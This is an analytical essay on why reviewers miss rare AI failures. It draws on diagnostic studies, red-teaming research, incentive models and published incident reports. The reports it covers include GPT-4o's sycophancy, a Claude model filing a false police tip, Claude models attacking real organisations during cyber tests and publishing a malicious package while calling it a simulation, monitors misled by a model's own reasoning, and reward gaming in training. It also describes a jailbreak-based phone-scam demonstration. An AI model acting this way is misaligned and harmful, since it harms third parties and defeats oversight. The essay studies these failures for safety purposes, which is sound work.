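### Doctors who were looking for something else

Medical students learn the saying "when you hear hoofbeats, think of horses, not zebras" as a warning against diagnosing rare diseases too readily. *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity processes underlying base rate neglect* cites evidence that medical professionals, too, choose rare categories more often than the base rates justify when a case has features of both a rare category and a common one.

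Doctors also miss uncommon conditions, and the question they start with seems to matter a good deal. In a study by Zamir that Hults and colleagues cite, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object after being asked to rule out melanoma. They judged the eye against the category the request had given them. They weren't defaulting to a common disease, since melanoma of the eye is itself rare. The group was tiny and there was no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how many would have recognized the iron poisoning if melanoma had not been mentioned.

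Garg and colleagues provide a better comparison, using brain scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists missed the lesions in 21 patients (35%) in routine readings. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in an average of only 4.5 patients (7.5%). The instruction also suggested that lesions were likely, so the two radiologists may have missed fewer partly because they needed less evidence to report one. Because all the patients had lesions, the study couldn't measure how many false alarms the instruction would cause.

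Doctors can fail to report a problem even when it is large and familiar. Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules in seven chest scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the 50, 33 did not report the breast mass and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Radiologists know what a breast mass is, but they were searching for nodules inside the chest wall, and this mass lay outside it.

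In all three studies, the doctors failed to report something rather than misclassifying it. Hults and colleagues describe a case closer to misclassification, in which a patient diagnosed with tuberculosis died of undiagnosed lymphoma. The cancerous cells may have looked like tuberculosis under the microscope. Doctors have less reason to look for another diagnosis once they have one that explains what they see. Similarly, a reviewer who reads that an agent's odd behavior came from a known software bug could have less reason to look for another cause.

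### Rare, unfamiliar and inconspicuous

An AI failure can be rare, unfamiliar, inconspicuous or any combination of these, and the evidence covers some combinations much better than others.

| Kind of case | Nearest evidence | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, familiar, easy to recognize | Searches for tools among everyday objects | After hundreds of harmless requests, an agent asks to delete a live database |
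| Rare, familiar, inconspicuous | Mammograms and mismatched faces | An agent weakens one test in a large code change |
| Common, familiar, inconspicuous | Programmers checking silent errors | Code passes its checks but fails on unusual inputs |
| Less common, with known signs in a new combination | The inverse base-rate effect | An agent runs tests as usual but also turns off logging |
| Unexpected, conspicuous | The gorilla in the lung scans | An agent that should be fixing a bug writes a long message to future copies of itself |
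| Unexpected, inconspicuous | A displaced nerve in simulated surgery | A model does slightly worse work when the task is safety research |

In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 50 surgeons and residents steered a thin camera toward a target. A loose screw and an optic nerve in the wrong place were unexpectedly in view. The screw stood out more, and 23 people noticed it, while only one noticed the nerve.

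The surgeons would have known what a displaced nerve was if someone had pointed it out, and the radiologists would have known what a gorilla was. None of these experiments tested people on something they had no category for, which is what a reviewer faces in the first example of a new AI failure. They also didn't test unfamiliar failures that are common, such as a new fault that appears in a third of sessions after a model update. Reviewers would see plenty of examples, but they might come to regard the fault as normal before anyone identified it.

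AI companies could fill part of this gap by adapting a method from *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021). The study gave physicians four written radiology reports to interpret, one of which contained either a misplaced exam finding or a quotation from the television show *Doctor Who*. When a company's researchers discover a new kind of failure, they could put an example in the review queue before telling the reviewers about it, then ask the reviewers to describe in their own words what the agent did.

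## Raters, red-teamers and reviewers of language models

Red-teamers try to make a model fail, so they see far more failures than someone who reads ordinary transcripts. That should protect them from the low-prevalence effect, at least for the failures they are looking for. But they can misclassify a failure they did not expect, especially if someone decided before the test which kinds of harm would count. People who check a model's everyday work are more likely to miss failures entirely, because nearly everything they read is acceptable.

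### Harm categories fixed in advance

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to make a model misbehave. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm too. Two drew harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and another used BeaverTails, whose questions fall into 14 categories of harm.

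Automatic tools can pass on definitions of harm in the same way. One interviewee used OpenAI's moderation tool to search real conversations, then kept only the prompts whose responses Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated as harmful. The resulting dataset left out any kind of harm that either tool missed.

People who built their own datasets typically chose categories from published lists. One fixed 22 categories before testing. Another read users' conversations with a chatbot and then sorted them into six types of risk. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that categories set in advance may leave out unexpected harms, while categories drawn up afterwards can include them but depend more on the researcher's judgment.

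The interviewees rarely challenged a definition once they had adopted it. One did remove 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench test set because its labels did not match his understanding of copyright violation. But his change narrowed what the dataset treated as harm, and covering a new kind of failure would require broadening it.

Rarity is unlikely to have caused this, since these datasets consist of material chosen to provoke failures. Some interviewees explained that they had few datasets to choose from, and one said he picked a dataset used in earlier papers so that he could compare his results fairly with theirs. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, who might have suggested other categories.

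The interviews can't show how many harms people misfiled, and the study did not compare different base rates. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so red teams at large AI companies may work quite differently.

A tester's instructions can also limit a search. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, 38 that relied on human testers and 190 that were automated. Some instructions only asked testers to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Some never explained what counted as harmful.

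To measure how much the wording matters, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, including ones run by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had an AI model rewrite each set for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy, each at three levels of detail. The model then wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions and sent them to five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another AI model judged whether each attack had worked, and 20,812 of the results were usable.

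| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named in medium detail | 16.1% |
| Harm named in most detail | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

The result for definitions fits the worry that a definition narrows the search, but it has the weakest statistical support of the four (p = 0.042). The researchers also did not assign definitions or examples at random, so some other difference between the five original texts could explain the results. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may simply make the target model more likely to refuse.

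More detailed instructions had no consistent effect. The most detailed ones produced the most successful attacks for psychological harm but the fewest for physical harm and harm to autonomy.

Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for switching to a different target model. At the average success rate of 17%, that would raise the rate to about 20%. The difference is modest, but it comes from a choice that a company may make without much thought.

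Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that testers weren't told to look for. This is surely right, but their simulation doesn't test it. They counted successful attacks but didn't record whether attackers came across other harms and miscategorized them. Because no people took part, there was also no experienced base rate to vary, and human testers may react differently to the same wording.

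### Testers who add to the list

Skilled testers can look for harms that aren't on an existing list. Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), its members point out that standard safety tests measure harms that people have already thought of. When a model gains an unfamiliar ability, the red team explores what could go wrong and helps define new categories of harm. It starts from possible real-world consequences and works backwards to how someone could cause them.

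In one case, the testers wondered how a scammer might use a persuasive language model. They got past the model's safeguards, told it about persuasion techniques and connected it to software that turned its text into speech and a victim's speech into text. This gave them a working demonstration of an automated phone scam. The method was new, although fraud is an old category of misuse.

Another case, the Microsoft team's study of how chatbots respond to users in distress, is better evidence that testers can widen a category. These users may have lost a loved one or talk of self-harm. They aren't attacking the model, so a tester who looked only for successful attacks could easily treat a harmful answer as ordinary conversation. The team is writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, including examples of acceptable and risky responses.

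Bullwinkel and colleagues show that testers can avoid misfiling when they have time, outside experts and the job of finding new harms. They don't show how often it still happens. Their paper is a company's account of its own work, with no miss rates and no comparison of base rates, and it can't include harms that nobody on the team recognized.

Their experience also may not carry over to people who supervise AI agents at work. A red-teamer can repeat a suspicious conversation or try a variation, but someone who approves an agent's commands usually has to decide on the spot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, because agents choose their own steps in many different settings. If so, supervisors will always face some kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet, and will have to recognize these on their own.

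### Where a programmer's check breaks down

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how such supervision fails when the error is a familiar kind. They used recordings of the 36 programmers' actions to trace how far each got with the 71 silent errors, which the automatic checks did not catch.

| How far the programmer got | Number of silent errors |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
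| Added only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the error but did not fix it properly | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

In about four out of five unresolved cases, the programmer never produced a test result that would have revealed the error. The programmer had such a result but misread it in only five cases. These proportions might change with failures that programmers had never seen before.

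One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example that came with the task would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a sensible test with canceled charges. A programmer had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance was not zero. (She could also find the mistake by reading the code.)

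The programmers' confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed a silent error. In the first half of the experiment, it averaged 4.30 on a five-point scale for errors they fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't. In the second half, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. The share of errors fixed ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the less experienced were not correspondingly less confident. Frequent use of AI agents made no clear difference.

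Asking how thoroughly people had checked worked somewhat better. Sixteen programmers fixed one of their two silent errors and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point higher for the error they fixed. But a 4 from one person did not mean more checking than a 3 from another, so a company would have to compare each reviewer's ratings with her own usual ratings.

Programmers also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent error, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code after they found the problem, so the difference is not clear evidence that more effort prevents misses.

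After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. Participants then fixed 51% of silent errors, up from 28%. They ran extra checks about as often as before (91% of cases, compared with 92%), but they chose better checks and were more likely to understand the results. One participant said an unexpected failure had made him suspect a trap.

A third of the tasks contained a silent error in both halves, so the true base rate stayed the same while participants' knowledge of it changed. The improvement is therefore consistent with an effect of experienced base rates, but practice is an equally good explanation. Confidence on these tasks hardly fell, from 4.17 to 4.09, even though participants had just learned that some of their finished work was wrong.

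The claim about base rates also matches what some users say about themselves. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when the stakes were low or time was short. However, people don't remember their own inattention very reliably, and several interviewees said they had noticed a lapse only after something went wrong.

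### Checking an answer that is probably right

Looking for more evidence doesn't necessarily help a reviewer who already expects the model to be right. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They read an AI model's answer, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

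Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and participants may have become more confident each time they confirmed one.

Some of this could be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer is 75% sure of an answer and then finds a source that supports part of it. If she would find such support for 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, she should now be 80% sure, even if the answer is wrong. For the other 40% of wrong answers, she would find no support, and her confidence should fall to 60%. Her average confidence across all the wrong answers should therefore be 72%, slightly lower than before.

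People who use the evidence properly should become less confident in wrong answers on average, but these participants became more confident. This is evidence of bias, though not conclusive, because the model was wrong on only about 12 questions, and online sources may also have been misleading on those questions.

Overall accuracy hid the problem. Participants answered 73% or 74% of the questions correctly, depending on whether they also received the model's suggestions for what to research. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 75% while catching none of the model's errors.

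Ten other people did the research without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing an answer moves both strong and weak reviewers' scores toward the model's own accuracy, though ten people are too few to be sure.

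In an earlier experiment with 192 people, half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy was not reliably higher. Considering an alternative seems to have made them less willing to accept the model's answer. This may matter for misfiling too, because a reviewer who sees only a harmless explanation of an agent's behavior has nothing to compare it with.

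Both experiments kept the model's error rate at 25%. They show that people can trust a model too much when they believe it is usually right, but they did not test whether people would trust it even more if it were right 99% of the time.

### When a strict mistake looks like competence

Reviewers may also trust AI more about one kind of mistake than another. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a 2026 experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw a student's work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers told some that a fellow teacher had given the grade and others that an AI system had. Both groups corrected overly generous grades about equally often, but teachers who believed the grade came from AI were less likely to correct one that was too harsh.

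If the teachers had only thought that AI seldom makes mistakes, they should have corrected fewer of its generous grades too. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks people see strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. If she is right, this is closer to misfiling than anything in the coding experiment, because a teacher would notice the low grade and attribute it to high standards. Her explanation is an interpretation, since the main result covers only whether teachers corrected the grade, not what they thought had happened.

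Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Programmers who often used AI agents were no better than others at fixing silent errors, so familiarity with AI doesn't seem to protect people much. A reviewer of language models might make the teachers' mistake by marking a needless refusal as sensible caution.

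Every grade in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment did not vary the base rate of errors. It also can't separate teachers' sensitivity to errors from their criterion for changing a grade, because that would require knowing how often they changed correct grades.

### Why vigilance costs more as failures become rarer

A reviewer may also miss failures because looking for them isn't worth the effort to her. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have built an economic model of this problem, which Knowledge at Wharton summarizes for managers. In the model, people choose how hard to check an AI system's work, and their employer can't observe their effort directly. The more reliable the AI becomes, the more the employer has to pay to keep them checking.

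The argument needs only a little algebra. Let p be the chance that the AI's output is wrong, q the chance that a reviewer who checks it catches and corrects the error, and k the cost to her of the effort. The final output is right with probability 1 − p if she accepts everything, and 1 − p(1 − q) if she checks. If she earns an amount R for each output that turns out to be right, checking raises her expected pay by pqR. She will therefore check only if

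R ≥ k/(pq)

Suppose checking an item takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and each error she misses costs the company $100,000.

| AI error rate | What checking saves the company, per item | Pay needed per correct item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8,000 | $12.50 |
| 1% | $800 | $125 |
| 0.1% | $80 | $1,250 |

Each tenfold drop in the error rate makes checking a tenth as valuable and raises the pay needed to get it tenfold. In the last row, $1 of effort would prevent $80 of damage on average, but the company would have to pay $1,250 to get that effort. Nearly all of that money would go to the reviewer for outputs that would have been right anyway. With these numbers, paying for checks costs more than it saves when the error rate is below about 0.4%.

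A company in this position might reasonably give up on human review and accept an occasional failure. It might also delay adopting better AI, or even choose a less reliable system to keep people alert. Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look. This makes p in the formula high for the items they check.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result. Pay that is proportional to the number of correct outputs has to grow at least as fast as 1/p. With more elaborate schemes, the minimum pay still grows, but only with the logarithm of 1/p if the reviewer is risk-neutral. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. The problem could therefore be much milder than the table suggests, if someone can design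 a scheme that comes close to this minimum.

The proof also assumes that pay can't be negative, which rules out fines, and that it can depend only on whether the final output is right. It therefore doesn't cover a bonus for each error the reviewer catches. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus of $1,250 per caught error would justify her effort and cost the company an average of only $1 per item. But she would earn it only about once in 1,250 items, which may be too rarely to motivate anyone. Someone would also have to confirm each error, or she could flag everything to collect the bonus.

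Yin and colleagues propose paying such bonuses for errors that the employer has planted. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a bonus of $25 is enough, however rare the real errors are. They tested the scheme only in simulations, where reviewers respond to pay exactly as the theory assumes. Real reviewers may care about doing the job well or about the people a failure could hurt. Bastani and Cachon doubt that professional norms alone can sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but they base this on a model of incentives, not on measurements of how people behave.

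### Telling low effort from a strict criterion

This economic explanation competes with the claim about base-rate bias, which is that a reviewer reads the transcript but judges it by too strict a criterion. In the economic model, she doesn't read it properly. The false-alarm rate can help distinguish the two explanations.

Suppose a reviewer with a d' of 2 catches 84% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable transcripts. If she then reads only half of the transcripts and approves the rest unread, she catches 42% of failures and wrongly flags 8% of acceptable transcripts, and the d' calculated from these overall rates is about 1.2. If she instead reads everything but raises her criterion until she catches only 42% of failures, she wrongly flags about 1.4% of acceptable transcripts, and her d' is still 2.

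By this test, low effort can't explain most of the low-prevalence effect in visual search, where Caruso and colleagues found no reliable change in sensitivity (d'). Low effort fits Sarno and Neider's phishing experiments better, because sensitivity fell when attacks were rare. The false-alarm rates needed to apply the test to people who supervise AI are mostly missing.

Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that weak incentives and low effort don't fully explain why people trust a language model's wrong answers. Participants in the main experiment recorded their screens while they did the research, so they can't have accepted the model's answers without looking. Some were also offered $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in wrong answers. But the language model was wrong a quarter of the time, often enough for checking to catch errors fairly regularly. The economic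 model predicts poor checking mainly when errors are much rarer.

Low effort and a low expectation of errors can also reinforce each other. Yin and colleagues assume that the reviewer knows the AI's true error rate, but in practice she has to estimate it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI system's ability affect their effort. Suppose the true error rate is 1% and the company pays $125 per correct item, which should be enough to make checking worthwhile. A reviewer who has seen few errors and believes the rate is 0.5% expects $1 of effort to earn her only 50 cents, so she stops checking. She then finds even fewer errors, which seems to confirm her belief.

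These studies show that people overlook AI errors, become too confident in a model's answers and trust its strictness. None of them varied how often an AI system misbehaved while people judged the same outputs, so they can't show how much worse any of this gets as failures become rarer. The nearest comparison is Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, which varied how often the faces differed but not how often the AI gave bad advice.

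One obvious obstacle is the time participants would need. Dissanayake and colleagues got their 71 silent errors from 36 people who did six tasks each. If only 1% of the tasks had contained a silent error, getting 71 would have required about 7,100 tasks, or about 20 hours of work per participant at six minutes per task. To separate the effect of effort from that of a change in criterion, the researchers would also have to vary the pay and record how often people rejected correct code.

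## AI incidents first taken for something ordinary

AI companies have published accounts of several real failures that staff or software first took for something ordinary. These cases are too few to establish a miss rate, but they show what people noticed, how they classified it and what changed their minds.

### A model that felt slightly off

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

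OpenAI's expert testers seem to have noticed the change first. They talk to each new model before launch, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Some worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it in these sessions.

Describing the model's flattery as a change in tone comes close to misclassifying it. The testers weren't wrong, since flattery does change a model's tone, but "tone" sounds like a matter of taste, and a model that encourages rash decisions can hurt someone. Their experience with earlier updates may have made the milder description seem more natural. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so testers had good reason to expect a new version to sound different.

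Experience with earlier updates explains the launch decision less well. The people who made it considered delaying the update because of the testers' doubts. But the automated evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, so OpenAI went ahead. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting these results over the testers' vibe checks.

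The favorable results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. None of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings, which OpenAI says can favor agreeable answers. A model trained on such ratings will probably do well on a test that uses them, even if it has become too agreeable.

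The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from feedback and other early signs that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which means that far more people used the model in those few days than could have tested it beforehand.

### Complaints that looked like the usual complaints

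People complain about AI models all the time, which makes a real fault hard to spot from complaints alone. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and some users got worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had persisted and become more frequent.

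The cause was faulty infrastructure, so this wasn't misbehavior by the model. But the staff had to judge whether an apparently ordinary signal meant anything, much as someone reviewing transcripts does.

Their first reading may have been reasonable. Suppose users normally complain about 1% of responses, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and complain about 10% of faulty responses. If 0.8% of responses are faulty, complaints rise to 1.07%. That increase is only 0.7 standard deviations (d' = 0.7), so even a careful analyst would often miss it on any one day. Averaged over 16 days, the same increase is nearly three standard deviations, provided the daily variations are independent. An analyst who judges each day separately could therefore miss a fault that is fairly clear in the 16-day average.

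Anthropic gives several other reasons for the delay. Its evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26 and caused different symptoms on different systems, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

On August 29, a routine change to how the servers shared traffic made the routing error much worse. At its peak, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them to the change, which had seemed standard. Their delay is the case's best evidence of base-rate bias, since most routine changes presumably cause no trouble.

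InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a similar case, in which three unrelated product changes in March and April made the coding agent worse. Anthropic again found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at first neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. This time the company began investigating in early March, but it didn't resolve the last of the problems until April 20.

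### A false murder tip marked as spam

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The site never forwarded the tip to the police, who later found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

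Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

Software, presumably a spam filter, first classified the tip as spam. That was partly right, because the tip was worthless and no detective lost time over it. But people have little reason to ask where spam came from, and the important fact about this tip was its source.

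The police didn't know the tip existed, so they couldn't have misjudged it. At Anthropic, the delay most likely happened because nobody had examined the relevant log. Base-rate bias therefore explains little of this case. The case would have been a better test of the bias if a detective had read the tip. She might have considered that it came from an honest witness, a mistaken one or a hoaxer, but probably not from an AI model practicing on web forms.

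Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the company's recent cases into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It describes their real-world impact as minimal. A false tip submitted through one such form may have had little impact partly because the site marked it as spam.

### Break-ins first called an operational failure

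In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic ran such exercises, built by an outside company, Irregular, and told Claude it had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and in four incidents Claude models attacked real organizations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three AI incidents that were first taken for something ordinary. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one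 company's application.

PyPI's automatic security system removed the package within about an hour. As with the false tip, software detected something harmful long before anyone learned that an AI model had produced it. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic started looking after July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment.

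Before then, few people had had the chance to misjudge these transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a harmful run.

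Anthropic misclassified the incidents after they were discovered. On July 30 it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' own tendencies. Anthropic relied heavily for this judgment on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the internet as part of a simulation.

Anthropic published evidence against this reading in the same report. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would not be okay on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic did criticize how far Mythos 5 went and noted that the line between the two kinds of failure isn't sharp.

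By August 31 Anthropic was describing the incidents as both a security failure and an alignment problem. On September 9, 41 days after the first report, it published a fuller assessment that withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed.

Experiments had changed its view. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received from other systems during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its actions. Researchers also replayed parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might be real, but took harmful steps about as often as before. It abandoned its original route for uploading the package only when researchers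 added an unambiguous statement that the connection was live.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence with bias and pursued its task recklessly. The company had reported milder forms of both problems in earlier models, so its staff already knew that such problems could occur. They gave too much weight to what the model had written about itself, a mistake closer to that of the examiners who accepted Madoff's explanations.

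An AI monitor made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested it on the transcripts. The monitor reads transcripts after an agent has acted, mainly to look for serious sabotage. The table compares it with the auto-mode classifier, which can block a coding agent's action before it happens.

| Model | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the transcript monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
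| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught the incident, probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

When researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions. The actions contained enough evidence to flag them, but the model's talk of a simulation had led the monitor to treat them as permitted. Auto mode may have missed most of the research model's actions because they looked like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which its instructions told it not to block. Reading hundreds of such exercises might lead a person to make the same mistake.

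### How much base rates explain

Anthropic staff also took a warning for normal variation when training Mythos 5. The company trained two versions of the model, one with early forms of several tasks that rewarded it for respecting limits and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. After further experiments, the company is reasonably confident that removing those tasks was a mistake.

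Scores had varied before, so staff had an ordinary explanation for the lower ones, which fits the claim about base rates. But they also had a reason to prefer that explanation, because the version that scored worse was more usable. OpenAI had a similar reason to discount its testers' doubts, because users liked the new GPT-4o. Neither account shows that managers applied direct commercial pressure to the decision, but in both cases staff had to weigh a weak sign of trouble against clear evidence that people preferred the product.

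OpenAI had a channel for vague concerns but gave them too little weight. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and personality problems were not formally a reason to delay. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such problems even when the evidence is qualitative. The Christchurch reports faced a different problem because Facebook's form had no fast route for the right category.

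Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in training environments, the tasks on which a model practices and earns rewards. Some flaws let a model earn the reward without doing the task. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

During a freeze of about a month that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix for various problems. Reviewers' expectations would have depended on how often such flags were right, but Anthropic hasn't published that figure. It wants to make its monitoring more precise, which suggests that false alarms were common. Reviewers who had seen many false alarms could easily have expected the next flag to be another. But they were also overloaded, because the company was producing environments faster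 than it could check them, so haste may explain the dismissals just as well.

Missing or unread evidence explains more of the total delay than any misjudgment does. In 2025 privacy rules kept engineers from reading some of the conversations they needed. In the cybersecurity tests the transcripts existed, but Anthropic went months without searching them for this problem. Base-rate bias may still plausibly be part of why the testers heard a change in tone and the engineers saw ordinary complaints. None of the accounts compares them with people who had seen failures more often, so the accounts can't show how much experience mattered.

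### The warnings that turned out to be nothing

These accounts include only failures that someone has recognized, so they leave out any that a company still treats as a quirk of tone or normal variation. The companies also wrote the accounts themselves and chose what to include. Anthropic has given METR, an independent AI evaluation organization, access to transcripts and staff so that it can investigate the cybersecurity incidents.

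Hindsight makes it hard to judge the people involved, because it makes the testers' remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off look like an obvious warning. The remark's value as evidence depended on how often testers said such things about updates that turned out fine. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious flaw and testers express unease about 80% of those. If they also express unease about half of the good updates, their unease raises the chance of a serious flaw only from 5% to about 8%. If they do so for just 10% of good updates, it raises the chance to about 30%. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had similar doubts, so outsiders can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

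Likewise, nobody has counted how many bursts of user complaints staff correctly dismissed as normal variation. A company that investigated every burst would spend most of its time on false alarms.

Staff also sometimes interpret an odd sign correctly. In February 2026, people at Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks with no mention of one. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its rewards, rather than as a harmless habit, and discarded three days of training. Such successes get less attention than failures, so a collection of incidents will make people look worse at classifying them than they are.

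Anthropic's second search for break-ins comes closer to a proper count. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly good evidence that this kind of failure was rare in those transcripts, but the search couldn't detect failures that involved no internet access.

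## A cell-labelling experiment and other ways to reduce misses

Companies that buy labels for training data often collect several answers for each item and keep the majority answer. This can correct one person's mistake, but not a bias toward "acceptable" that most of the voters share. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found a case where voting increased misses, then tested three changes to the labeling process on a working platform.

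### When a majority vote adds misses

In an older experiment, students at Vanderbilt University sorted photographs of white blood cells into normal cells and abnormal ones, called blasts. The students knew how common blasts were in each block, and after some practice they got no feedback. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the students missed 51% of the blasts.

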